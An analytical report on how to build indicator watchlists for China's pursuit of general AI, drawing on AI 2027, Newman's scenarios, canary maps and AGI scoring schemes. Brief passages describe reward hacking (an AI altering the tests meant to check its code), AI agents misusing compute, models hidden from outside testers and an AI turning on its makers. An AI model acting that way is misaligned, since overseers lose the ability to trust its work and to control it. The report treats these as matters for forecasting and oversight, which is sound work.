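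In their 2025 report, Hannas and colleagues make the best case for keeping so much weight on the other routes by collecting doubts about language models from leading Chinese scientists. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, says that enlarging existing models cannot produce general AI, and likens what China has achieved with them to climbing Everest when the goal is the Moon. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences thinks AI must mirror the structure of the brain. Tang Jie, who founded the language-model company Zhipu, is less absolute. He expects larger models to keep improving for a long time, but thinks human-level AI will also need to be "embodied in the world".

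Some of these critics have a stake in the answer. Zhu founded his institute on the premise that language models are a dead end, and Zeng is building a rival system. Hannas and colleagues make this complaint about American companies that promote language models, but it applies equally to Zhu and Zeng.

They also looked for the doubts in published research, searching for papers since 2021 that mentioned both general AI and language models. They found 78, rejected 15 as off topic and highlighted 24 that address weaknesses of language models. These 24 are weaker evidence of doubt than they appear, because a paper about a weakness is often an attempt to fix it. Several offer better ways to prompt or fine-tune language models, which is mainstream work. Only three have titles that describe brain-inspired methods, and none is about brain-computer interfaces. The search terms favoured papers on language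 models, so the count can't show how much brain research China does, but it also doesn't show that Chinese researchers are abandoning language models.

The report's main technical claim, made by Hannas and colleagues in January 2025, was that language models had no core "reasoning engine" and that step-by-step methods like those in OpenAI's o1 had not solved the problem. Less than two years later, OpenAI's models were resolving open mathematical problems, which is evidence against that claim. A defender could credit much of the improvement to reinforcement learning, which Hannas and colleagues describe as modelled on how the brain learns from rewards. But that would mean the American laboratories are doing brain-inspired AI too, so the term would no longer distinguish an alternative to their approach.

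In the 2022 pilot, Hannas and colleagues separate projects that run mathematical descriptions of real brain processes from looser kinds of inspiration, including the argument that all AI is brain-inspired because intelligence first arose in brains. To tighten the label, a watchlist should count only the first kind. Beijing may also fund alternatives to language models for political reasons. The 2025 report suggests that officials dislike these models partly because they are hard to censor.

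Brain-computer interfaces now look much more like a medical industry than a path to general AI. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) describes an implant, newly approved by China's regulator, that helps people with spinal injuries grasp objects using an air-powered glove. Inside BCI's *Chinese Academy of Sciences names brain-computer interfaces a priority field* (2026) reports that the academy's plan to 2030 lists interfaces and AI as separate priorities. The two fields are still somewhat connected. Li (2026), in *Chinese regulators aim to accelerate integration of BCI technology with AI*, reports on a plan to combine them around Beijing, and in 2022 the start-up NeuraMatrix openly aimed to increase healthy people's mental powers. The list could cover this with one entry that applies only if an interface measurably improves healthy people's reasoning or memory.

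The same researchers have turned to embodied AI, meaning AI in robots, drones and vehicles. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a critical pathway to AGI. The pilot listed embodiment as a possible indicator in 2022, but it was not one of the three areas. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, gives more ordinary reasons for Beijing's interest, including a labour shortage, economic growth and military power, and mentions AGI only as a possible benefit. A boom in robot factories is therefore poor evidence of work on general AI.

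The pilot gave too much weight to interfaces and probably too much to brain-inspired research. Someone compiling a list today should devote most of it to mainstream work, with a few entries for AI that models the brain and for robots that learn skills they can transfer to new tasks.

### Existence, deployment and transformation

A target also has to specify a stage, and Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. A capability *exists* once an AI system has it, probably inside the company that made the system. It reaches *deployment* when people build it into widely used products or ways of working. *Societal transformation* begins when the capability measurably affects things like productivity, jobs or the balance of power between countries.

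The stages can be decades apart. American factories took two to four decades to get industry-wide productivity gains from electricity. AI may spread much faster, since companies can deliver software over the internet, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

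A security analyst usually needs to know when a capability exists. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, which is a concern even if the model isn't for sale. The analyst's list would include chip purchases, hiring, secrecy about particular projects and signs that a laboratory is using a stronger model than the one it sells. An economist studying the effect on jobs would follow wages, vacancies, business surveys and productivity figures. A Chinese company's decision to hold back its best model for six months might alarm the security analyst but give the economist nothing to record. If the company halved the price of an old model, the economist would probably care more than the security analyst.

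The security analyst has the harder job because the evidence is inside a foreign company. Outsiders can sometimes estimate inputs, such as the amount of compute used for training, but Sarma and colleagues treat targets based on inputs as a crude supplement, since the same input can produce very different capabilities and developers can work around a threshold.

The choice of what to detect affects policy as well as evidence. In war games held in 2024, which Sarma and colleagues cite, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

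### Four questions that people run together

When officials ask whether China is "pursuing" general AI, they may want to know whether it is trying, how large the effort is, how capable its systems are, or how far ahead or behind it is. Good evidence on one of these questions can be nearly useless for another.

Plans and public statements are mainly evidence of whether a country is trying to build general AI. Huawei's investment plan, for instance, aimed for general AI by 2030, and the Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that Beijing wants both AGI and wide use of today's AI. But statements are easy to make, and they don't show how much money or talent follows. Horizon Robotics, for example, opened a laboratory with general AI in its name, but its head wanted only a small team.

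An analyst needs figures for spending, staff and chips to judge the size of the effort, and these are often missing. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that nobody knows exactly how much China's research system spends. Size is also a poor guide to capability. In 2021, Alibaba announced a model with 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and promoted it as the world's largest, but an analyst would have had to test it to find out what it could do.

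Distance from the leader is the hardest to judge, because analysts would have to run the same tests on both countries' best systems, including any they have not released. It also depends on how fast the leader advances, so China could make rapid progress and still fall further behind.

The pilot mostly covers whether China is trying to build AGI, with some evidence on the size of the effort. Hannas and colleagues left measures of progress for later and did not compare China's future capabilities with other countries'. Yet one of their main reasons for watching was that China wanted a first-mover advantage, which depends on how close it is to AGI compared with other countries. A reader could mistake evidence that China is trying for evidence that it is close. Policymakers need to know how close it is. The think tank CNAS (2026), for example, sets out American choices in phases that run from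 neither the United States nor China having AGI to both having it.

### A worked target statement

Here is one target an analyst could use:

*By the end of 2028, an organisation in China will have an AI system, released or not, that can complete AI research projects that would take a skilled researcher a month, with no human help after the initial instructions.*

The list's user is an American official preparing for AI talks with Beijing, through a channel the two countries' leaders agreed to set up in May 2026. The analyst would test the statement against three rival hypotheses: Chinese companies are expanding to sell the kinds of AI they already have; organisations are using the general AI label to attract state money; or they are really trying to build general AI but will still fall short in 2028.

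Changing any one element changes what belongs on the list.

| Element | In the example | Changed to | Effect on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | China | Britain | An ally might let American evaluators test its models, so fewer indirect signs are needed |
| Capability | Month-long AI research projects | Help with designing pathogens | Biological data and specialists matter more, and very large data centres matter less |
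| Stage | Exists | Widely deployed | Sales, prices and business surveys replace signs of secret or internal use |
| Time span | To the end of 2028 | To 2040 | Brain research, university training and new chip factories become worth following |
| User | Official preparing for talks | Official controlling chip exports | Chip purchases, smuggling and domestic chip production move to the top |
| Rival hypotheses | Commercial growth, a fashionable label, falling short | Add dependence on copying foreign models | The analyst looks for advances that appear in China first |

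The rival hypotheses also help the analyst decide which signs to keep. A company would be almost as likely to build a new data centre if it just wanted to sell more chatbots, so a new data centre does little to support the target hypothesis. If the company were turning away paying customers to free up chips for AI agents running their own experiments, commercial growth would be a much less convincing explanation.

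## Indicators drawn from AI safety scenarios

An analyst who has settled on a target, such as an AI system that completes month-long research projects by itself, still needs to know what signs would suggest it is getting close. People who study AI safety have written detailed scenarios of how advanced AI might arrive and go wrong. In the 2022 pilot, Hannas and colleagues pointed out that analysts could infer indicators from these scenarios. Some indicators on their own list seem to come from such scenarios, but they did not describe how to derive them.

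### From a story to a list

The analyst first breaks the scenario into steps, each of which could happen without the next. For each step, the analyst records what evidence it would leave, who could observe that evidence, and what else could produce it.

The reader of a scenario sees every step, so analysts can easily forget to ask who in the story could see it. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), for example, a British government institute has a deal to test the leading American company's models before deployment. The company counts only public release as deployment, so the institute doesn't learn about the far stronger models the company uses internally. British analysts who had chosen "our testers find a jump in ability" as their indicator would have missed most of what happens in the scenario.

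Considering other causes usually shows that a sign is weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose a company stops releasing its best model. It may be keeping the model for its own research, but it may also be short of chips, or the model may have failed a safety test. The analyst can look for evidence that fits one explanation better than the others.

Some steps in a scenario would leave no evidence that outsiders could see. Analysts should keep these steps on the list and mark them as blind spots, so that nobody takes a lack of reports to mean there has been no progress.

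### AI that speeds up AI research

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with four others, including the forecaster Eli Lifland. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Their story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which trains AI to do AI research, makes faster progress as a result, and pulls ahead of its American rivals and a Chinese company called DeepCent.

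AI 2027 uses a multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress at OpenBrain, its fictional AI company. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026, then rises to 3 in January 2027, 4 in March (when AI takes over coding completely), 10 in June and 50 in September.

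An outsider would struggle to notice the early part of this speedup. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to extra compute, which keeps growing at its usual pace. If algorithmic progress runs at *m* times its normal speed, overall progress runs at roughly (*m* + 1)/2 times its normal speed. When *m* is 1.5, overall progress is only 1.25 times as fast as normal, which an outsider could mistake for an ordinary good year. When *m* is 10, it is more than five times as fast, but by then OpenBrain has had fully automated coding for three months without telling the public, and it announces AGI in July.

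China's actions in the scenario are easier to observe. In mid-2026 the government begins to nationalise AI research. It sends more than 80 per cent of new chips to a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power station and plans to move the best researchers there. In February 2027 its spies steal one of OpenBrain's models.

Here is what an analyst might get by breaking up the story and applying it to a developer in China or anywhere else.

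| Step | What it might leave visible | Who could see it | What else would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trains AI mainly to do AI research | Job notices, papers and products centred on coding agents | Anyone | Coding agents sell well |
| AI takes over most coding and runs experiments | Fewer new engineers, but no drop in output | Staff; outsiders see only the hiring | Cost-cutting |
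| Algorithms improve faster | The same ability costs less to run each month | The developer; outside testers, roughly | A price war, or methods copied from a rival |
| The developer keeps its best model for itself | Announced results that its public models can't match; rationed customers despite new chips | Staff and some officials; outsiders by inference | Safety testing, high running costs |
| The state concentrates chips and researchers | Construction, power lines, researchers changing address | Satellite operators, suppliers, foreign colleagues | Ordinary industrial policy |
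| The developer pulls ahead | A lead on independent tests that rivals fail to close | Outside testers, after release | Training aimed at those tests |

Every sign in the table has an innocent explanation, and the earliest ones are the easiest to explain away. A Chinese company that sells coding agents is unremarkable, but it becomes more notable if it also stops hiring engineers and rations customers' access while its chip supply grows.

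In the story, the thieves copy the model in less than two hours, and one of OpenBrain's own monitoring agents detects the unusual transfer. The best evidence about a Chinese programme would then come from an American company's security team, and an analyst who reads only Chinese sources would miss it.

### How the forecast has held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they predicted, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. They calculated the 65 per cent by averaging across categories, because 7 of the 15 quantitative predictions were about compute, which they consider less informative than what AI can do. A plain average of all 15 would have given 75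 per cent.

The scenario predicted that AI would score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that respondents to a separate survey also overestimated the test score, and greatly underestimated revenue. An analyst who tracked only test scores would have reported slower progress than one who tracked only revenue.

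One error, about the size of the leading company's lead, affects the last row of the table. Lifland and Kokotajlo had imagined OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but they judged that the real gap between the top American companies was two months at most. A reader commented that naming a leader no longer made sense because the companies were ahead in different areas. "Pulls ahead" is therefore too vague for a watchlist. The entry should specify a test and a gap, such as a six-month lead on long software projects.

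Their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was also behind schedule, mainly because they decided their starting point had been too high. This is the most important number in the scenario, and the evidence for it conflicts. In a controlled trial by METR, early-2025 coding tools made software developers slower, while Anthropic's technical staff reported in a later survey that AI had roughly doubled their coding speed. The tools and settings were different, and research speeds up by much less than coding does because researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

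The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. When the story came out in April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their median dates were later. That July, they moved their median for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

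The scenario is more useful for the order of events than for their dates. Analysts can still attach a date to each entry on a list, as long as they revise it. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe their own method in much the same way. They write out a detailed path of events, wait, check how fast real events are following it, and adjust the forecast. Analysts could also adopt a good practice from *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026), which grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027 and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

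### Writing a slow story as well

A single scenario can't show which signs are worth watching, because many of the signs it predicts would also appear if it were false. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (Newman, 2025), the software engineer Steve Newman therefore described two scenarios, the slowest path for AI that he could defend and the fastest he could take seriously, and looked for the differences between them. He defined AGI as AI that can replace people, at a reasonable cost, in more than 95 per cent of economic activity.

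In Newman's slow story, AI gets better at problems with clear right answers, but such problems are only part of anyone's job. If AI did half of a researcher's work instantly and couldn't help with the rest, the researcher would finish only twice as fast. AI researchers get about that much of a speedup in the slow story, and by 2035 AI has become as ordinary as the smartphone without radically changing the world. In the fast story, AI produces good training data for its successors, and compute can replace both human data and human talent. Even in that story, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs.

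| Observation | Slow story | Fast story |
|---|---|---|
| Impressive scores on maths and coding tests | Yes | Yes |
| Good work on tasks with no clear right answer | Little | Yes |
| Agents that work reliably for hours on the open internet | Still disappointing after 2030 | Widely used from 2026 |
| Breakthroughs as large as the first reasoning models | One every few years | At least one a year |
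| Spending on data centres | May pause | Keeps multiplying |

An analyst can cross out the top row because high test scores appear in both stories. But the size of an achievement can still matter. In the slow story, AI has particular trouble with problems that take people more than a few hours. OpenAI's models have since resolved open problems that mathematicians had worked on for far longer, which counts against the slow story even though mathematical answers are easy to check.

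Newman thought the most important question was how far AI was speeding up AI research, but he doubted that anyone outside the leading laboratories could tell. He therefore used public signs as substitutes, and some are better than others. Growing investment in data centres, for example, would distinguish between his two stories, but it does little to rule out ordinary commercial growth. To apply his method to the worked target, an analyst would write one story in which a Chinese laboratory automates its research and another in which it grows just as fast by selling ordinary products, and keep only the signs that appear in the first story and not the second.

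### What researchers would look for

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 AI researchers they invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

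Milestones, or evidence that would change the participant's mind, came up in 22 of the interviews. The most common was coding ability, which came up in eight. What Field and colleagues call existence proofs, demonstrations that AI can do some piece of research at all, even unreliably, came up in five. Productivity growing until companies no longer need researchers came up in three, as did a measured boost to researchers' own productivity, which one participant put at tenfold.

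The counts are small, the sample wasn't random, and one person sorted the answers into categories, so the examples are more useful than the counts. A professor at a Chinese university suggested an AI writing 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, software used to build many AI models. A non-profit researcher would be impressed by an AI that trained a small language model with very little human help. A doctoral student wanted to see AI invent a new training method and show that it works on a fairly large model.

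An analyst could check the first two fairly easily, but they mostly test whether AI can carry out research designed by someone else. Fifteen participants distinguished this from coming up with good ideas or telling them from bad ones, and many expected the ideas to be harder. If they are right, the indicators for coding will appear well before AI can run a research programme, and a list should track the two kinds of work separately.

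Some participants preferred to track the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. One assumed from METR's figures that this length was doubling every four months and expected AI to reach 40-hour tasks after about five more doublings. That would take about 20 months, until the spring of 2027.

Outsiders can measure task length on models a company has released, but they would depend on the company for most of the signs in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), such as how much code AI agents write and how helpful staff find them. Clymer and colleagues would consider most of a laboratory's research automated once losing its AI agents would hurt more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. A manager could make a reasonable guess about that, but a foreign analyst would have little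 evidence. They offered no specific metric for the more dangerous stage, when AI could rapidly improve itself with little human help or compute.

Secrecy may also grow as the research speeds up. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models that could do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. Two participants considered the decision to keep such models internal a milestone. A gap between a company's announcements and its products is therefore one of the more valuable indicators for a watchlist, although safety testing or a chip shortage could also cause it.

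### Scenario entries on the China list

Several indicators on the pilot's list use terms from AI safety, and most of these are weak because other causes could produce the same evidence.

"Reward hacking" normally means that an AI games a task's scoring instead of doing the task, for example by altering the test meant to check its code. In 2022 an analyst might have taken this as a sign of unusually capable AI. Ordinary commercial models now do it too, so it no longer distinguishes an advanced programme.

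Hannas and colleagues use the term differently, in an endnote, to describe China joining international AI safety projects to win trust so that monitors look the other way. But a country that joined such projects sincerely would attend the same meetings and sign the same statements. An analyst could learn more by checking whether a Chinese laboratory follows at home the precautions it recommends abroad.

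"Attention to the control problem" means attention to how people would keep control of AI more capable than themselves. The entry is presumably based on the idea that a laboratory starts to worry about this when it expects to build such a system. But researchers from Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote *Bare Minimum Mitigations* with Western colleagues, and people can work openly on the problem without being close to building such a system. A better entry would draw on the precautions that Clymer and colleagues recommend, such as tools to catch a company's own AI agents misusing its compute. If a Chinese developer advertised for engineers to build those tools, that would suggest the developer already had such agents or expected to have them soon.

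A "singleton" is a single power that makes the most important decisions for the whole world. The pilot pairs the word with the Chinese character *ba* (霸), which means something like "hegemon". Chinese officials routinely accuse the United States of hegemony, so a search for that character would return many ordinary diplomatic statements.

Statements about an "AI arms race" are just as common. Even in *AI 2027*, people use the phrase loosely for years before the White House takes it seriously in August 2027. Governments in the story then change their behaviour by moving chips, guarding buildings and vetting staff. Such actions deserve more space on a watchlist than speeches.

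Scenario language also makes poor search terms. In the pilot's bilingual keyword list, "intelligence explosion" is translated as *zhishi baozha*, which means "knowledge explosion". The list also includes "relative strength index (RSI)", a stock-market measure. In AI safety, RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which the list has as a separate entry. An automated search would repeat these small mistakes every day.

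### Unlikely stories and vivid ones

A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it has six steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following the one before, the whole story has about a 26 per cent chance of coming true. Lifland accepted this in *50* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He thought the goals that the AI develops in *AI 2027* had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right, and that any other specific guess would also have been unlikely. He still preferred to make a specific guess because readers can disagree with it and build on it.

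He also explained why choosing the most likely event each month would make a story worse. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, yet over two years it has about an even chance of happening at least once. Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably had too few strange events.

An analyst building a watchlist can use a scenario's early steps even if its ending is wrong, so the low odds of the whole scenario matter less. For example, AI may take over coding at a Chinese laboratory even if no one steals a model and no AI later turns on its makers. The early steps are also better founded. Kokotajlo and his co-authors based their account of 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends, and warned that their uncertainty grew substantially after that. Analysts should be much more careful with a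 warning that depends on every step in the scenario.

The complaint that a vivid story crowds out the others is harder to answer. Lifland said that people find a scenario more real and pressing than an abstract argument, which is why his team wrote one. For the same reason, analysts may keep looking for its details. An analyst who built a list of indicators for China from *AI 2027* would look for stolen models and one enormous guarded data centre, and might pay too little attention to Chinese companies that release open models. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* expected open models to fade. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* calls this the essay's clearest miss, with consequences for its argument about geopolitics.

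Kokotajlo and his co-authors tried to limit the problem by writing two endings and offering prizes for rival scenarios. But both endings follow the same first two years, so the second adds little to a list of early signs. An analyst would do better to collect scenarios from people who disagree about how general AI will arrive, including some in which China builds it without theft or a central project. The analyst can be more confident in a sign that appears early in several of these scenarios, provided it doesn't also appear when nobody is building general AI.

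## Indicators drawn from what general AI is thought to require

An analyst can start from the finished system instead of imagining how events might unfold. The analyst lists what a general AI would need to be able to do, finds out which of those abilities current AI lacks, and watches for each gap to close. The list works for any country, since a Chinese system would need a good memory just as much as an American one. But it depends on somebody knowing which abilities matter. Researchers have been writing these lists for years, and some are now old enough to check.

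### The canary method

A full list of what AI can't do would be too long to watch. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021), which builds on the earlier paper *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), proposes shortening it to milestones on which many later ones depend, so that reaching one gives early warning of the others. It calls these milestones *canaries*, after the birds that coal miners used to detect bad air.

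Analysts first choose a target event and ask experts what stands in its way. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking people to speculate outside their field. A machine-learning researcher may not know what human-level AI would take, but does know where everyday methods fail, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines seem to lack. The analysts then turn each limitation into a milestone, so "needs too much data" becomes "learns well from small amounts of data". Interviews work well for collecting the first list, and a larger survey can show which milestones most experts accept.

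Next, the experts draw a map of how the milestones depend on one another. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes further progress on B possible or, if the experts agree on a stricter meaning, that B can't happen without A. They may draw separate maps and merge them in a moderated discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree.

Finally, they pick the canaries. A milestone qualifies if it has many outgoing arrows or is a bottleneck on the way to something important. Cremer and Whittlestone would set a low threshold, because missing a canary could do far more harm than wasting some attention on a false one.

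Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on human-level AI, which they defined as AI that performs like an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant work. The milestones came from Cremer's earlier interviews with 25 experts in fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience, who named 34 limitations of the AI of the time, from grammar to conscious perception. The experts took no part in the later steps, so the three canaries are the opinion of Cremer and Whittlestone, who drew the map themselves and called it "far from definitive".

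One canary is the ability to form representations that break what a system perceives into reusable parts. A system with this ability could see a red cup, represent the colour separately from the cup, and apply "red" to something else. Another is flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, retrieve it in a new situation and update it. The last is "positing unobservables", or reasoning about things a picture doesn't directly show, such as a person's intentions.

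Cremer and Whittlestone explain enough of their arrows to redraw part of the map:

```
Reusable representations
 ├─> grammar
 ├─> mathematical reasoning
 ├─> concept formation ──> positing unobservables ──> causal reasoning
 └─> flexible memory
      ├─> reinterpreting old data
      ├─> learning from changing data
      ├─> continual learning
      ├─> acting where feedback is slow or unclear
      └─> analogical reasoning
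```

A system can't store everything it perceives in full detail, so it needs compact representations before it can have a flexible memory. Flexible memory should make continual learning possible, because a system that keeps learning has to retrieve and correct what it learned before. In this part of the map, reusable representations have four outgoing arrows and lead, directly or indirectly, to all 11 other milestones. Flexible memory has five arrows and leads only to those five milestones. Positing unobservables has one arrow here, so its place among the canaries must depend on the rest of the map.

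An analyst could use the map to decide how much a piece of news matters. If a Chinese laboratory demonstrated flexible memory, the analyst should expect progress on five other abilities and start looking for it. Better mathematical reasoning would matter less by this measure, because nothing else in this part of the map depends on it.

### Which canaries have AI systems passed?

Cremer and Whittlestone didn't attach a test to any canary, so whether language models have passed the one for reusable representations depends on how strictly one reads it. The models have clearly reached two of the milestones that depend on such representations, grammar and mathematical reasoning. If they did so by acquiring the underlying ability, the other milestones on the map should follow, but they may not if the models learned grammar and mathematics in some other way.

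Models have probably passed the canary for unobservables, at least in text, since they can explain what a character wants even when the story never mentions it. They have made the least progress on flexible memory. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored zero in 2025 on tests for storing new long-term memories, and in February 2026 Hassabis still counted continual learning among the main gaps. An AI agent can write notes to a file and search them later, which helps on a long project, but the underlying model doesn't learn from them.

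Some of the arrows also look doubtful. On the map, analogical reasoning depends on flexible memory. But by late 2026 the best model solved nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of finding an abstract rule from a few examples, even though it isn't clear that models have a flexible memory. An analyst who had waited for the memory canary before expecting such results would have been surprised.

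Cremer and Whittlestone expected errors like this. They warned that maps become less reliable as the target gets more abstract, and that a canary might give little notice if the later milestones followed quickly. They also worried that a good map would show developers what to work on next. A narrower target would make the map more reliable. For the worked target of month-long AI research projects, an analyst could ask people who supervise AI agents why they take tasks back. If many of them said that the agent forgets decisions it made last week, memory would be a canary for that target too, based on failures they had seen.

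### Etzioni's four canaries

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed canaries of his own in *MIT Technology Review* in 2020. He left out games such as Go because human designers had done most of the work of framing the problem. He also left out the full Turing test, in which a machine must pass as human in conversation, because a machine that passed it would already be human-level AI.

| Canary | What Etzioni required | Position in late 2026 |
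|---|---|---|
| Framing its own learning problems | AI that decides what it needs to learn, sets targets and collects the data | Partly passed: agents can do much of this once someone gives them a goal |
| Self-driving cars | Human-level driving, including in unusual situations | Partly passed: driverless taxis operate, but only in certain areas |
| AI doctors | Interviewing patients, weighing complications and consulting colleagues across a wide range of cases | Partly passed: AI does very well at diagnosis in simulated cases, which is only part of the job |
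| A limited Turing test | A substantial conversation with an assistant such as Alexa on a rich topic | Passed by chatbots since about 2022 |

Etzioni thought that people would have "ample time" to design off-switches and set limits once a canary died. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* objects that an AI able to do a doctor's whole job would already be close to human level, and that preparing for such a system could take many years. The evidence so far partly supports both views. Chatbots met the criterion for the conversation canary about four years ago, and experts still disagree about whether general AI exists, so that canary did leave some time. But developers' methods for controlling advanced AI remain imperfect, so it is not clear that the time was ample.

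Etzioni also made the mistake of testing a consumer product instead of a research model. To show how far away the conversation canary was, he asked Alexa a question about a trophy that didn't fit into a carry-on bag because "it" was too large, and Alexa couldn't answer. A reader of the *Response* pointed out that GPT-2, a research model released the year before, had already raised the best language-model score on such questions from 63 to 71 per cent, against about 92 per cent for people. Analysts can make the same mistake if they judge a country by the products its companies sell instead of the best models its researchers have described.

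### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Canaries show which abilities to watch. To say how far a system has come overall, an analyst needs a scale. The best-known one is Levels of AGI, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. Its levels, as described in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), compare a system with people:

| Level | Required performance |
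|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A system gets a separate rating for breadth, either narrow or general. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is a "Virtuoso Narrow AI" because it plays one game better than almost anyone. To count as Competent AGI, a system must reach the 50th percentile across most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI by roughly this standard and adds that the first system to reach it will already be superhuman at many things.

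The scale gives people a shared vocabulary, but it is too coarse for a watchlist. *Characterizing AI Agents* puts both Bard, Google's chatbot of 2023, and the much more capable GPT-4.5 at the Emerging level, so an analyst who reported only the level would have recorded no change. The scale's measure of breadth is even coarser, with only two settings, and the same paper proposes five grades instead. One of the upper grades is for AI that can work across most areas of human thinking.

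Assigning a level is also hard. To rate a Chinese model Competent, an analyst would need to know how well the median skilled adult does at most cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, finds that existing tests don't cover the full range of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

### The ten-domain score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides its comparison with a well-educated adult into ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results.

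| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The ten rows are more useful to an analyst than the total. GPT-5 was 43 points short of AGI, and 22 of those points were in the three kinds of memory, so those three are the abilities to watch. Anybody can run the tests by hand, so analysts could also score a released Chinese model.

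The total can mislead, though. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a simple average lets strength in one ability hide the absence of another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and no way of storing new memories would score 90 per cent, even though it couldn't learn a new job. If Hendrycks and colleagues had used the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, GPT-5 would have scored zero. That would also mislead, because it would hide the progress since GPT-4.

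The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so the open problems that OpenAI's models have since resolved wouldn't add any points. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure human-level thinking and don't try to predict automation or economic value. An analyst watching for a target such as month-long AI research projects would need to know about the kind of progress that the score leaves out.

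*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which audits competing definitions of AGI, credits the ten-domain score with fixing its structure in advance, so that a developer can't pass by picking the abilities its model is good at. But the definition doesn't state whether a system may rely on careful prompting, so two testers could give the same model different scores.

The project's website still shows scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so 57 per cent is not a measure of AI in late 2026.

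### RAND's five indicators

Sarma and colleagues organise their 2026 list for RAND around what a government would need to decide. Their table has five indicators, and for each they describe the position in early 2026 and what to monitor.

| Indicator | Position in early 2026 | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) | Expert level on some tests, well below it on newer ones such as ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath | Tests that reward general reasoning over memory |
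| Automation of AI research | AI greatly helps with programming, but people direct the research and think of new hypotheses | Share of research tasks automated, and AI's part in new research directions |
| Economic utility | Some workers are more productive, with no visible effect on national statistics | Productivity, and how deeply firms adopt AI |
| Compute investment | The largest training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Costs, and whether more compute still brings more ability |
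| Sensitive capabilities, such as cyberattacks and biology | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | Security agencies' evaluations |

Only three of the five are abilities. The other two are compute, an input to development, and economic utility, a later result. This mix makes sense for a government that cares about consequences, but an analyst asking whether a capability exists should give economic utility little weight.

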